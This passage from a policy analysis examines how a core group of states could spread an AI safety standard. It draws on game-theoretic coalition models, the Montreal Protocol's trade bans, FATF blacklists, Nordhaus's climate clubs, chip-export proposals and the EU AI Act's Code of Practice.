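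In a simple example, ten identical states each decide whether to adopt a standard. Each adoption places a burden of 3.5 on the adopting state and gives all ten states a benefit of 1, including those that have not adopted. A state that adopts alone gains 1 against its burden of 3.5, a net loss of 2.5. If all ten adopt, each gains 10 against the same burden, a net gain of 6.5.

Suppose further that:

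- every adoption adds the same benefit, and every state knows all the numbers;
- states join or leave one at a time;
- members decide together whether to keep the standard, and drop it if it costs them more than it brings.

With three members, each would receive 3 and pay 3.5, so they would drop the standard. With four, each receives 4 and nets 0.5, so four is the smallest group whose members gain from the standard. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then drop the standard and the leaver would get nothing.

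The six outsiders each receive 4 and give up nothing, so they are much better off than the members. An outsider that joined would receive 5 but give up 3.5, leaving it with 1.5, so it stays out. A group that started with five members would shrink for the same reason, since a member netting 1.5 could leave and receive 4 while the other four carried on.

The stable core is therefore four states. Those four gain 0.5 each and the six outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 26. If all ten adopted the rules, the total would be 65.

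More states make the shortfall worse. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the stable core still has four members and achieves only 4 percent of the possible gain. Barrett concludes from both models in his 1994 paper that when many states share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what they would do anyway. In one model, states interact repeatedly and can punish a defector later. This doesn't solve the problem, because punishment works only if the punishers would not rather forgive the defector and start again.

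Making the standard more valuable doesn't help either. If each adoption brings everyone 1.2 instead of 1, three members are enough for each to gain more than its costs (3.6 against 3.5), and the stable core falls to three. Members stay only because the group would collapse if anyone left, and when the standard is more valuable, the group can lose more members before it collapses.

These results are gloomier than the historical record. States have concluded more than a thousand multilateral environmental agreements, and practically every state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Some of those agreements may demand little more than their members would have done anyway, which would fit the model. But the Montreal Protocol demanded a great deal. The most obvious difference is that the example assumes members can't make staying out less attractive.

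### A loss for staying out

Suppose each member can now impose a loss of 0.6 on each outsider. An outsider still gains 1 from each member's adoption but loses 0.6 through that member's penalty, so it keeps 0.4 per member. Members' payoffs do not change.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | An outsider that joins would net | A member that leaves would net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 (the others drop the standard) |
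| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | – | 3.6 |

If four states adopt the rules first, the group still does not grow, because an outsider's net gain would fall from 1.6 to 1.5 if it joined. With a core of six, the seventh state raises its net gain from 2.4 to 3.5 by joining. Each later state gains more from joining than the one before, so all ten eventually join. No state then wants to leave, because leaving would cut its net gain from 6.5 to 3.6.

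With five members, an outsider would gain by joining, but a member would also gain slightly by leaving (1.6 instead of 1.5). The group grows to ten if an outsider moves first, but falls back to four and stays there if a member does. Two core groups with identical rules could therefore end up at very different sizes because of a single early decision.

Now suppose the benefit is excludable: members impose no losses, but 0.6 of the benefit from each adoption goes only to members. An outsider again keeps 0.4 per member, so every figure in the table stays the same. In this example, withholding a benefit and inflicting a loss have the same effect on an outsider's choice. They would differ politically, and they would also differ in the model if the loss exceeded 1 per member, because outsiders would then be worse off than if the standard had never existed.

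Small changes in the loss can change how many states join. If it is 0.63 instead of 0.6, a core of four states grows to ten without help. If it is below about 0.28, even nine members can't attract the last state. Members could also avoid starting too small by agreeing that the standard takes effect only once six states have signed.

The least realistic assumption is that excluding outsiders doesn't hurt the members, since real trade penalties also hurt the states that impose them. The assumption that all states are identical also matters. If one state lost 7 by joining instead of 3.5, perhaps because its voters care strongly about sovereignty, it would stay out even with the other nine inside, because it would net 3.6 as an outsider and only 3 as a member. Denmark's position on the euro looks somewhat similar.

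States can sometimes redesign a rule so that staying out no longer gives outsiders an advantage. In 2022 the EU agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, after decades of mostly failed tax harmonisation. The rules allow one state to collect tax that another has declined to charge. A low-tax state may then lose both the revenue and its advantage, which removes much of what made taxation a common-pool problem.

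### The parts of an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard would produce several benefits at once, and a core group could withhold some of them but not others.

A standard that makes a global accident less likely protects everyone, including states that refuse to adopt it, so the adopting states could not withhold this benefit from outsiders. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, or spread through computer networks beyond its developer's control, the harm would extend beyond the states that had neglected to test it.

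An outsider gets this protection from the members' adoptions whether it joins or not, so the protection does not affect its decision. In the example, the outsider compares the cost of 3.5 with two gains: the 1 that its own adoption brings it and the 0.6 per member that it could not get outside. With four members the gains total 3.4, which is less than the cost, and with five they total 4, which is more. A government convinced that AI might cause a catastrophe can therefore have no more reason to join than an unconvinced one, unless it also believes that its own adoption would noticeably reduce the danger.

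The example treats every state's adoption as equally valuable, but if a few developers account for most of the risk, the states that host them can reduce it far more than others can. A state that gained 4 from its own adoption would adopt even if nobody else did, because the benefit would exceed the burden of 3.5. The United States and China could reasonably believe they are in that position, so the belief that AI is dangerous bears directly on their decision. A state without frontier developers removes little risk by adopting but also gives up little, which is one reason many states might sign a standard that still covers hardly any frontier development.

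Market access is the easiest benefit to withhold. Members could bar the sale of models that have not passed the required tests, and they could accept one another's results, so that a model tested in one member state could be sold in all of them. Each new member would then enlarge the market a developer could reach with a single test, which is the kind of benefit Kölliker ranks highest. However, a foreign developer could submit its export models for testing while its government stayed outside, so market access may bring in companies more readily than states.

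Incident warnings also become more valuable with each new contributor. If one developer discovers a way around a common safeguard, a quick report lets others fix theirs. Members could share these reports only with contributors, but if they withheld a serious warning, a developer outside the group that uses the same safeguard might have an accident that spreads to members. Members would therefore probably share the most serious warnings with everyone. Outsiders could predict this, so the threat of exclusion is credible only for routine reports, which are less valuable.

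Evaluation expertise is probably easier to keep within the group. It includes trained staff, testing methods and test questions. Members have a safety reason to restrict the questions, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. But staff change jobs and researchers publish their methods, so the advantage shrinks unless the group keeps producing new work.

A more serious problem is that all three excludable benefits are worth least to the states whose adoption would matter most. The United States has a large market, many of the leading developers and its own government testing body. A smaller state might join mainly for the expertise, while the United States would mostly be supplying it. This resembles the risk-sharing schemes that Schimmelfennig describes, in which the states that need them least are the first to leave.

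A core group could attract outsiders by concentrating on benefits that even the largest state cannot produce alone. For example, it could give American agencies incident reports from Chinese developers that the agencies cannot reliably get any other way. Tests that other governments accept would also save American companies from repeating them in every foreign market.

### Could outsiders overtake a slower core?

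Staying out of an AI safety standard might give outsiders the power to make it irrelevant. Polluters who stay out of a treaty save money, but they don't usually gain that power. If the members' developers spend time on tests and safeguards while outsiders do not, the outsiders could catch up and then take the lead. The members would lose customers and researchers, and perhaps a military advantage. The standard would also no longer cover the most capable models, because outsiders would be making them.

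In Kölliker's terms, this would move an AI standard towards the common-pool end of the scale. Each outsider might also gain from each member's slower pace, for instance by winning that member's customers. If that gain is 0.2 per member and the loss in the example stays at 0.6, a core of six shrinks back to four instead of growing to ten, and the tipping point rises from five to seven. If the gain is 0.4, the last outsider stays out even when all nine others have joined. These figures don't include what the members lose when their customers leave.

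The objection is more worrying if outsiders are close behind, and recent measurements suggest that many are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months. For Chinese models, many of which are open, Epoch reported an average lag of seven months since 2023.

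OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. If a standard required a six-month delay today, members with a four-month lead would lose it. Outsiders that kept up their pace and released without waiting would have comparable models on sale about two months before the members did.

But the lag doesn't show how fast outsiders would progress without a leader to follow. Followers read the leaders' papers, copy product ideas that have worked, and sometimes train their models on the output of better ones. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would have less to copy, so some of them would slow down too. The real gap may also be larger than estimated, because followers may do better on the published benchmarks used for such estimates than in ordinary use. However, the gap could be only weeks if the outsider were one of the leading American companies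 rather than an open developer.

The usual reply to the objection that standards slow developers down is that safety work need not slow them much. Some of it takes little computing power. In 2022 OpenAI reported that training its largest GPT-3 model to follow instructions and avoid some harmful output took less than 2 percent of the computing power used in the original training. Developers now spend a much larger share on later training, so the figure no longer reflects their budgets. It also covers work that made the product more useful, which a company would do without any standard. A standard matters most for work that a company would otherwise skip, and that work is likely to take more resources.

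A common standard's effect on its members' lead over outsiders depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. Suppose the members lead by four months and testing holds back each release by one month while their researchers carry on with the next model. The lead that customers see falls to three months and stays there. If the standard instead slows the members' development by 10 percent and the outsiders keep their pace, the lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and disappears after forty months.

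Requirements for testing and incident reporting mostly add expense rather than delay, provided that evaluators work quickly and start before training has finished. The fear that outsiders will overtake those who adopt these requirements first therefore seems exaggerated. That fear is much better founded when a rule forbids a developer to continue past a capability threshold until its safeguards are good enough, because nobody can say in advance how many months that will take.

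## Making it costly to stay outside

A core group can also put pressure on outsiders by refusing to trade with them. In the ten-state example, a modest loss for each outsider was enough to expand a group of six to all ten states, but this assumed that members lost nothing by imposing it. The founders of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, tried this approach, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

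### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and cleaned circuit boards. When they escape, they drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. A country that gives them up protects every other country too, so each has an incentive to free ride on the others.

Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They included the United States, Japan and the main western European producers. Members had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and later cut it by half.

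The Montreal Protocol had a critical-mass clause. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 16* required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. Eleven small countries therefore could not have brought the protocol into force, and a large consumer could ratify early without having to cut back while most of its competitors carried on. The first members comfortably passed the two-thirds mark, and the protocol took effect in January 1989.

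The penalties for outsiders were in the original text. UNEP's *Article 4* gives them in stages:

- Within a year, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from any state outside the protocol.
- Within three years, they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban those from outsiders too.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs.

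Members also had to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help an outsider produce the chemicals. But they could exempt an outsider that met the protocol's limits and submitted data to prove it, so a state could avoid the penalty without joining.

The treaty also restricted exports to non-members. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports (British government edition, FCDO 1990), so a member could have met its limit by selling its surplus to non-members. To prevent this, the 1987 text provided that from 1993 members could no longer subtract those exports, and a 1990 amendment banned them. The amended version of UNEP's *Article 4* shows that members also extended the import ban to chemicals they added later.

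The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used little CFC per person delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still stayed out because both expected demand for refrigerators to grow enormously. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified the protocol, every UN member had joined.

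The rules became stricter as the membership grew, although Barrett's model predicts a small group in this field. The developed members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 1996, and LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* records five amendments.

### Substitutes, trade or money?

The simplest rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to replace. DuPont, the world's largest producer, was already developing alternatives when it announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The American government had calculated that the benefits to Americans alone, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would far exceed the cost, so the United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did.

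That explains why the core was large and willing, but a manufacturer in a poorer country still had to buy new equipment and more expensive chemicals. South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC industry and exported cars, refrigerators and electronics to the protocol's members, joined in 1992. Taiwan is even better evidence for the effect of trade measures. It could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, and it got no money from the fund, but it still phased out CFCs on the developed countries' schedule. Both depended heavily on exports, so the threat of trade restrictions was serious for them.

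China and India had much larger home markets and less to lose from the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties. The penalties had been in the text since 1987, but the two countries joined soon after members offered financial help through a fund. However, the import ban only started in 1990, so the fund and the first real penalties arrived at nearly the same time. Nobody can say how long China would have held out against the penalties alone.

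It is also hard to measure the effect of a threat that members rarely have to carry out. Comparing treaties helps somewhat. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) summarises Barrett's later review of treaties on global public goods, which found that very few made countries invest much more than they would have anyway, and that those few included outside penalties. But governments probably agree to penalties more readily when they already take a problem seriously, so their commitment may explain part of the difference.

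Trade measures seem to have mattered most for exporting countries that were neither rich enough to want the treaty for its own sake nor large enough to ignore its members' markets.

### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

A group can also make staying outside costly by publishing a list. The G7, a group of seven large economies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its sixteen original members agreed on forty recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

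Criminals could move their money to countries outside the group, so in June 2000 the task force named fifteen "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Cayman Islands and Russia. It told members to have their banks examine business with these places more closely, and threatened further measures against places that did not reform. The listed governments had no vote on the recommendations, and most had never promised to follow them.

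Many of the listed governments changed their laws quickly. The task force took the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama off the list within a year. The Philippine president signed the country's first money-laundering law on 29 September 2001, a day before the task force's deadline. The task force found the law too weak, and the Philippine congress tightened it in 2003. Russia passed a law in 2001, left the list in 2002 and became a member of the task force in 2003. By October 2006 the task force had removed every name from the list, including eight that it had added in 2001.

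The lists work because banks act on them. A bank in New York that handles payments from a listed country has to do more checks and runs a greater risk of a fine, so it may charge more or stop handling them. The members' governments don't need to impose a tariff or negotiate with anyone, so the penalty puts little burden on them, but it hurts ordinary people in listed countries who send or receive money across borders.

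The evidence on actual compliance is weaker. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76 percent of countries complied with the forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. These figures mainly describe laws and institutions. The task force separately assesses whether these work, using eleven outcomes such as whether courts convict launderers, and it acknowledges that countries do much worse on this test. Membership does not guarantee effective controls either. Denmark had belonged to the task force since the early 1990s, but between 2007 and 2015 about €200 billion, much of it suspicious and from Russia and other former Soviet states, passed through the Estonian branch of the country's largest bank, Danske Bank. Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are hard to assess because launderers hide what they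 do.

An AI group that relied on lists would probably see the same pattern. A listed government can pass a testing law within months, but finding out whether its regulator would stop a release takes much longer.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus tried to work out how large a penalty would have to be. He starts from the incentive to free ride on climate policy. He calculates that if each country considers only its own damage from climate change, the average carbon price will be about 12 percent of the efficient level. Countries can do slightly better by forming groups, but in his simple model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

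His alternative is a climate club. Each member uses a tax or tradable permits to keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. Members also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members.

Nordhaus tested this in a model with fifteen regions, using 2011 data on their output, emissions and trade. He combined four minimum carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, a program started with some set of members and let randomly chosen regions join or leave if all of those regions gained, until it could find no more such changes.

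With no tariff, no region joined. At the two lower carbon prices, all or most regions joined even with very low tariffs. A price of $50 required high tariffs, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. The more the club demanded of its members, the heavier the penalty it needed. Thirty-eight of the 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff produced a stable club.

His example of the United States shows where the incentive comes from. It assumes that the other high-income countries have joined and that the minimum price is $25. The last row of the table excludes the gain the United States would make by charging tariffs on others, leaving only the loss it would suffer from tariffs if it stayed out.

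| Penalty tariff | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |
| 4 percent, without the gain from charging it | −1.2 | −8.6 | 7.4 |

*Billions of 2011 dollars a year.*

In Nordhaus's model, more than four-fifths of the advantage of joining comes from what a large buyer gains by taxing imports. A moderate tariff makes foreign sellers lower their prices, so members profit from punishing outsiders. This avoids the problem Barrett found with ordinary punishments, which also hurt the states that impose them. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Retaliatory tariffs could wipe out the members' gain, and the remaining $7.4 billion of the advantage is small enough that a determined group of outsiders might wipe that out too.

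### The EU's carbon border charge

The closest real policy, the EU's carbon charge on imports, is much milder. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge follows the price EU producers pay for emission permits, and importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A foreign government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

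The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034, as it withdraws the free permits that its own producers receive. In 2026 it applies to only about 2.5 percent of the emissions it will eventually cover, and importers will not start buying certificates for that year until February 2027. The reactions so far are therefore mostly to costs that exporters expect later.

Some of the EU's trading partners have moved towards carbon pricing. Türkiye, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law for an emissions trading system in July 2025. China extended its system to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, though it had planned to include more industries long before the EU adopted its border charge. The British government plans its own border charge from 2027 and has agreed to work towards linking its permit market with the EU's.

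Other countries have fought the charge. Russia complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. When the charge took effect, China's commerce ministry objected that the EU's default estimates of emissions from Chinese goods were unfairly high. India had long called the charge discriminatory. The trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026 did not exempt it, but India did get a promise that any flexibility the EU gave other countries would apply to it as well. The European Commission had promised the United States in August 2025 to work on more flexibility.

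That last promise could do more damage than an open refusal. If the most powerful outsider gets an easier version of the rule and others have a right to the same terms, the rule weakens without bringing anyone in. The EU has backed down before. In 2012 it tried to make foreign airlines pay for emissions from flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, the US Congress authorised the government to forbid American airlines from taking part, and the EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights within the year.

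### Certifying countries for AI safety

Trager and colleagues propose trade penalties for countries that don't meet minimum AI safety standards. States would create an International AI Organization to set the standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would oversee the developers. Certified states would bar imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

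The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but cannot close a route. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds the country does not meet ICAO's standards. So an airline that wants to fly to the United States needs a competent regulator at home.

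Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, each member has to decide whether to punish an outsider and would prefer that another member did it. With this condition, a member that failed to enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that founders would need more political will to accept the stricter terms, and that if a few important markets left, others could follow.

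Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the system could begin with a few major players, since their trade rules would give others a reason to join. The organisation could also help small countries by inspecting developers for governments that lacked the experts to do it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise treats practical support as a way to give more countries access to advanced AI, because future rules may restrict access where governance is inadequate. Such support would serve a purpose similar to the ozone fund's, though neither China nor the United States needs it.

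The scheme leaves out military AI, so a certified state could meet every civilian standard while its armed forces trained a dangerous model in secret. Governments would probably insist on this exemption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur in the AI rules it examines, and that states often govern these areas through unpublished documents.

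### Can a government stop an AI service at its border?

Customs officers can seize a cylinder of CFCs. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes mandatory licences for importing and exporting ozone-depleting chemicals, which give officers a document to check. An AI service reaches its users over the internet from a data centre that may be on another continent, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

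Governments can still act against the company. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Some Italians got around the block with software that hid their location, but a business is unlikely to run its customer service that way, and it needs a contract and an invoice. A ban can take away most of a developer's revenue in a country even if it doesn't stop every user. Losing that revenue may be enough to make the developer lobby its own government for certification, though a ban offers less protection against someone who wants the model for an attack.

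Goods made with the help of AI are much harder to control. A car looks the same whether its designers used a certified model or an uncertified one. The ozone treaty's members faced this problem with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided that a ban was not feasible. The Forest Stewardship Council's system traces wood from the forest to the shop by checking every company that handles it, but a manufacturer may use AI thousands of times a day in every department. An AI group would do better to start with AI services and leave out goods made with them.

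Trade law gives another reason for a narrow ban. Trager and colleagues expect that restrictions could pass the World Trade Organization's "necessity test", which considers the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The last factor could be a problem if a developer in an uncertified country submits its model to a member's evaluators and the model passes every test. Barring that model would be hard to defend, because members could instead admit any model that passes. The ozone treaty avoided a similar difficulty by exempting countries outside it that met its limits. Exempting individual developers would be fairer, but it would give their governments less reason to join.

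Freely downloadable models weaken the ban further. Their developers may earn nothing from copies used inside a member state, so they lose little if the state bans those copies. Members could forbid companies to sell services based on uncertified models, and large cloud providers would mostly obey, but members could not recall copies that people already have. Since the best open models are only months behind the frontier, anyone willing to break the rules would still have a capable alternative.

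### Chips as a reason to join

Open developers still need advanced chips to train their models, so a group could instead apply pressure by restricting chip exports. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met international safety rules and tracked their chips. He takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material to other countries only under international safeguards.

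Chips suit this purpose better than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield points out that many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has six to 59 manufacturers. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in the agreement. Stockpiling would not protect outsiders for long, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. The controls would also affect few ordinary buyers, since they would cover only about one chip in 400,000.

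Belfield acknowledges three risks: smuggling, resentment among excluded states, and tension with China. On China, he compares his proposal with the export controls of 2024, which denied the country advanced chips whatever safety rules it adopted. His agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. This is a good argument if the offer is credible, but Washington has changed its chip rules repeatedly since then, partly in trade negotiations. A government that expects its access to chips to depend on the next deal has little reason to rewrite its safety laws to gain that access.

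The agreement would also need a way to check what buyers do with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses Belfield's proposal as its example of a treaty with a verification body and notes that such a body needs different things from hardware than a domestic regulator does. A national regulator can demand a company's records, for instance, while foreign inspectors may have to rely on evidence from the chips. Belfield's whole case also depends on computing power remaining the main source of AI progress. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the pressure to join.

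### The cost of enforcement and the risk of retaliation

The ozone treaty's members gave up little when they banned CFC imports from outsiders, because they made most of the world's CFCs themselves. A group of AI regulators without the United States would give up much more by barring American AI, because its own companies would lose many of the best models while their American competitors kept them. A ban would also raise no revenue, unlike the tariffs in Nordhaus's proposed climate club. A tax on uncertified AI services would raise some revenue and still let companies buy them, so members might find it easier to maintain than a ban.

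Including the United States would remove most of this cost, because the group could then supply its own models and would control much of the chip supply. The penalties would therefore work best once the United States, the member the group most needs, had already joined. They could still help the group bring in smaller states that buy AI from it, much as the ozone treaty brought in South Korea.

Outsiders would also retaliate if they could. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. A middle-sized country that barred uncertified American models could expect similar treatment and might have to choose between its AI rules and access to its largest export market. A larger group such as the EU could hold out longer, but the EU gave way on the airline charge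 when several large countries objected at once.

China has shown that it can retaliate against technology controls too. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its restricted lists. Less than two weeks later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In November, the two governments suspended these measures for a year, though neither had changed its AI safety rules. The United States suspended its restriction because the threatened shortages would have been too expensive.

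## Rules that spread through a large market

A government with a large enough market can change how foreign companies behave without signing an agreement or penalising any other country. Companies comply with its rule to sell there, and some then follow the rule everywhere because one way of working is cheaper than two. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, after the state whose limits on car exhaust pushed manufacturers to build cleaner cars for other US states too. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes a larger version, in which the EU sets rules for much of the world's commerce without needing other countries' cooperation.

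Foreign governments remain outsiders, however, so nothing commits them to the rule, and a company can stop following it abroad whenever that becomes cheaper.

### When a company follows one rule everywhere

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives five conditions:

- The market must be large compared with the company's other markets.
- The government must have the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules, including the power to shut a company out.
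- It must want stricter rules than other governments do, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the looser ones as well.
- The target of the rule must be unable to move. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of the products they buy, but a tax on financial transactions can drive trading abroad.
- Keeping different standards for different markets must be impractical or too expensive. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

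The first condition depends on the company as well as the market. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but Bradford found that the rules had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in the EU.

Apple's response to two EU laws shows how much the last condition matters. In 2023 it put the USB-C charging socket on its new iPhones worldwide, before the EU required it. When another EU law made it allow rival app stores in 2024, it did so only for users in the EU. Making iPhones with a different socket for each market would have required a second production line, while varying a software setting by region costs very little.

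An example shows when a developer would sell one compliant version worldwide, sell a separate version in the EU, or withdraw from the EU. Suppose its worldwide sales would be worth 100 without any rule, including 25 in the EU. Testing to the EU's standard costs 3, and the compliant version loses 2 percent of sales wherever the developer offers it, perhaps because it refuses more requests.

- If the developer sells the compliant version everywhere, it keeps 95.
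- If it sells the compliant version in the EU and the original elsewhere, it keeps 96.5, minus the cost of maintaining a second version.
- If it leaves the EU, it keeps 75.

The EU's rule therefore spreads if a second version costs more than 1.5. If only 4 of the 100 came from the EU, the developer would keep 96 by leaving, more than it would by selling the compliant version everywhere. It would leave unless it could maintain a second version for less than about 0.9.

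The testing cost of 3 does not affect whether the developer makes one version or two, because the developer pays it either way. A rule that only requires tests therefore spreads more easily than one that makes the product less attractive to customers.

Developers have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe before. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU two months later than in most of the world. Both cases had more to do with data protection than with AI safety, but they show that developers may not comply with a market's rules immediately, even when it has about 450 million people.

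Bradford also argues that companies which have adapted to a strict rule often lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors who sell only at home face the same burden. She calls this the de jure effect, and the effect on companies alone the de facto effect. She thinks the stricter regulator wins and foreign governments can do little about it, whereas the political scientist Daniel Drezner expected rival standards whenever the great powers disagree. Her view seems too strong, since China and the United States forced the EU to retreat on its airline charge within a year. Her argument works best when the foreign government doesn't care enough to retaliate.

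### What the EU requires of AI developers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main test of these ideas for AI. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They cover any developer that supplies the EU market, wherever it is based.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every such developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

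The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Fines on this scale give a developer with many European customers a strong reason to comply, though one with few may prefer to leave the market.

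While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict which parts of it would spread beyond the EU in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They thought this depended heavily on how early in development a company would have to create separate versions for the EU and elsewhere. A company can add a warning label at the end, but changing a basic feature early on ("early forking") may leave it with two separate products to maintain. They expected some companies to follow the EU's rules worldwide for certain high-risk products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers.

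That forecast is still untested. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that general-purpose models might follow EU rules worldwide, and the content of the rules partly supports this. A developer can't sensibly limit its assessment of whether a model could help with a biological attack to European users. Its copyright policy covers the data that goes into a model it sells everywhere. But it can apply a filter or a label only in Europe, and release a model in the United States first and in Europe once the documents are ready.

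### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories. In September 2026 the positions were:

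| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, so the list has since shrunk, but the large developers have all stayed. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI accepted the safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation.

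Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act, an EU regulation, still binds it and every other developer supplying the market. The code is only one way to prove compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, which The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes is lost to companies that decline. Those companies must find another way to convince the AI Office that they comply, as xAI must for transparency and copyright.

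Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent out its first formal questions on 24 August 2026. The questions showed that the office expected developers either to have signed the code or to be meeting the code's three chapters by other means.

Companies that sign therefore get a benefit that others don't, and they give up little freedom by signing. That probably explains much of the code's success, and it makes the signatures poor evidence of what companies would accept if no law backed the code. The Chinese developers' absence is harder to interpret, but those with open models probably have little European revenue to lose.

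### Has practice changed outside Europe?

Clear cases of a developer changing its US practices because of the AI Act are hard to find. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* web form lets people request documents about its models or complain about copyright. The form shows that OpenAI has set up a procedure for the Act, but not that it trains or tests models differently.

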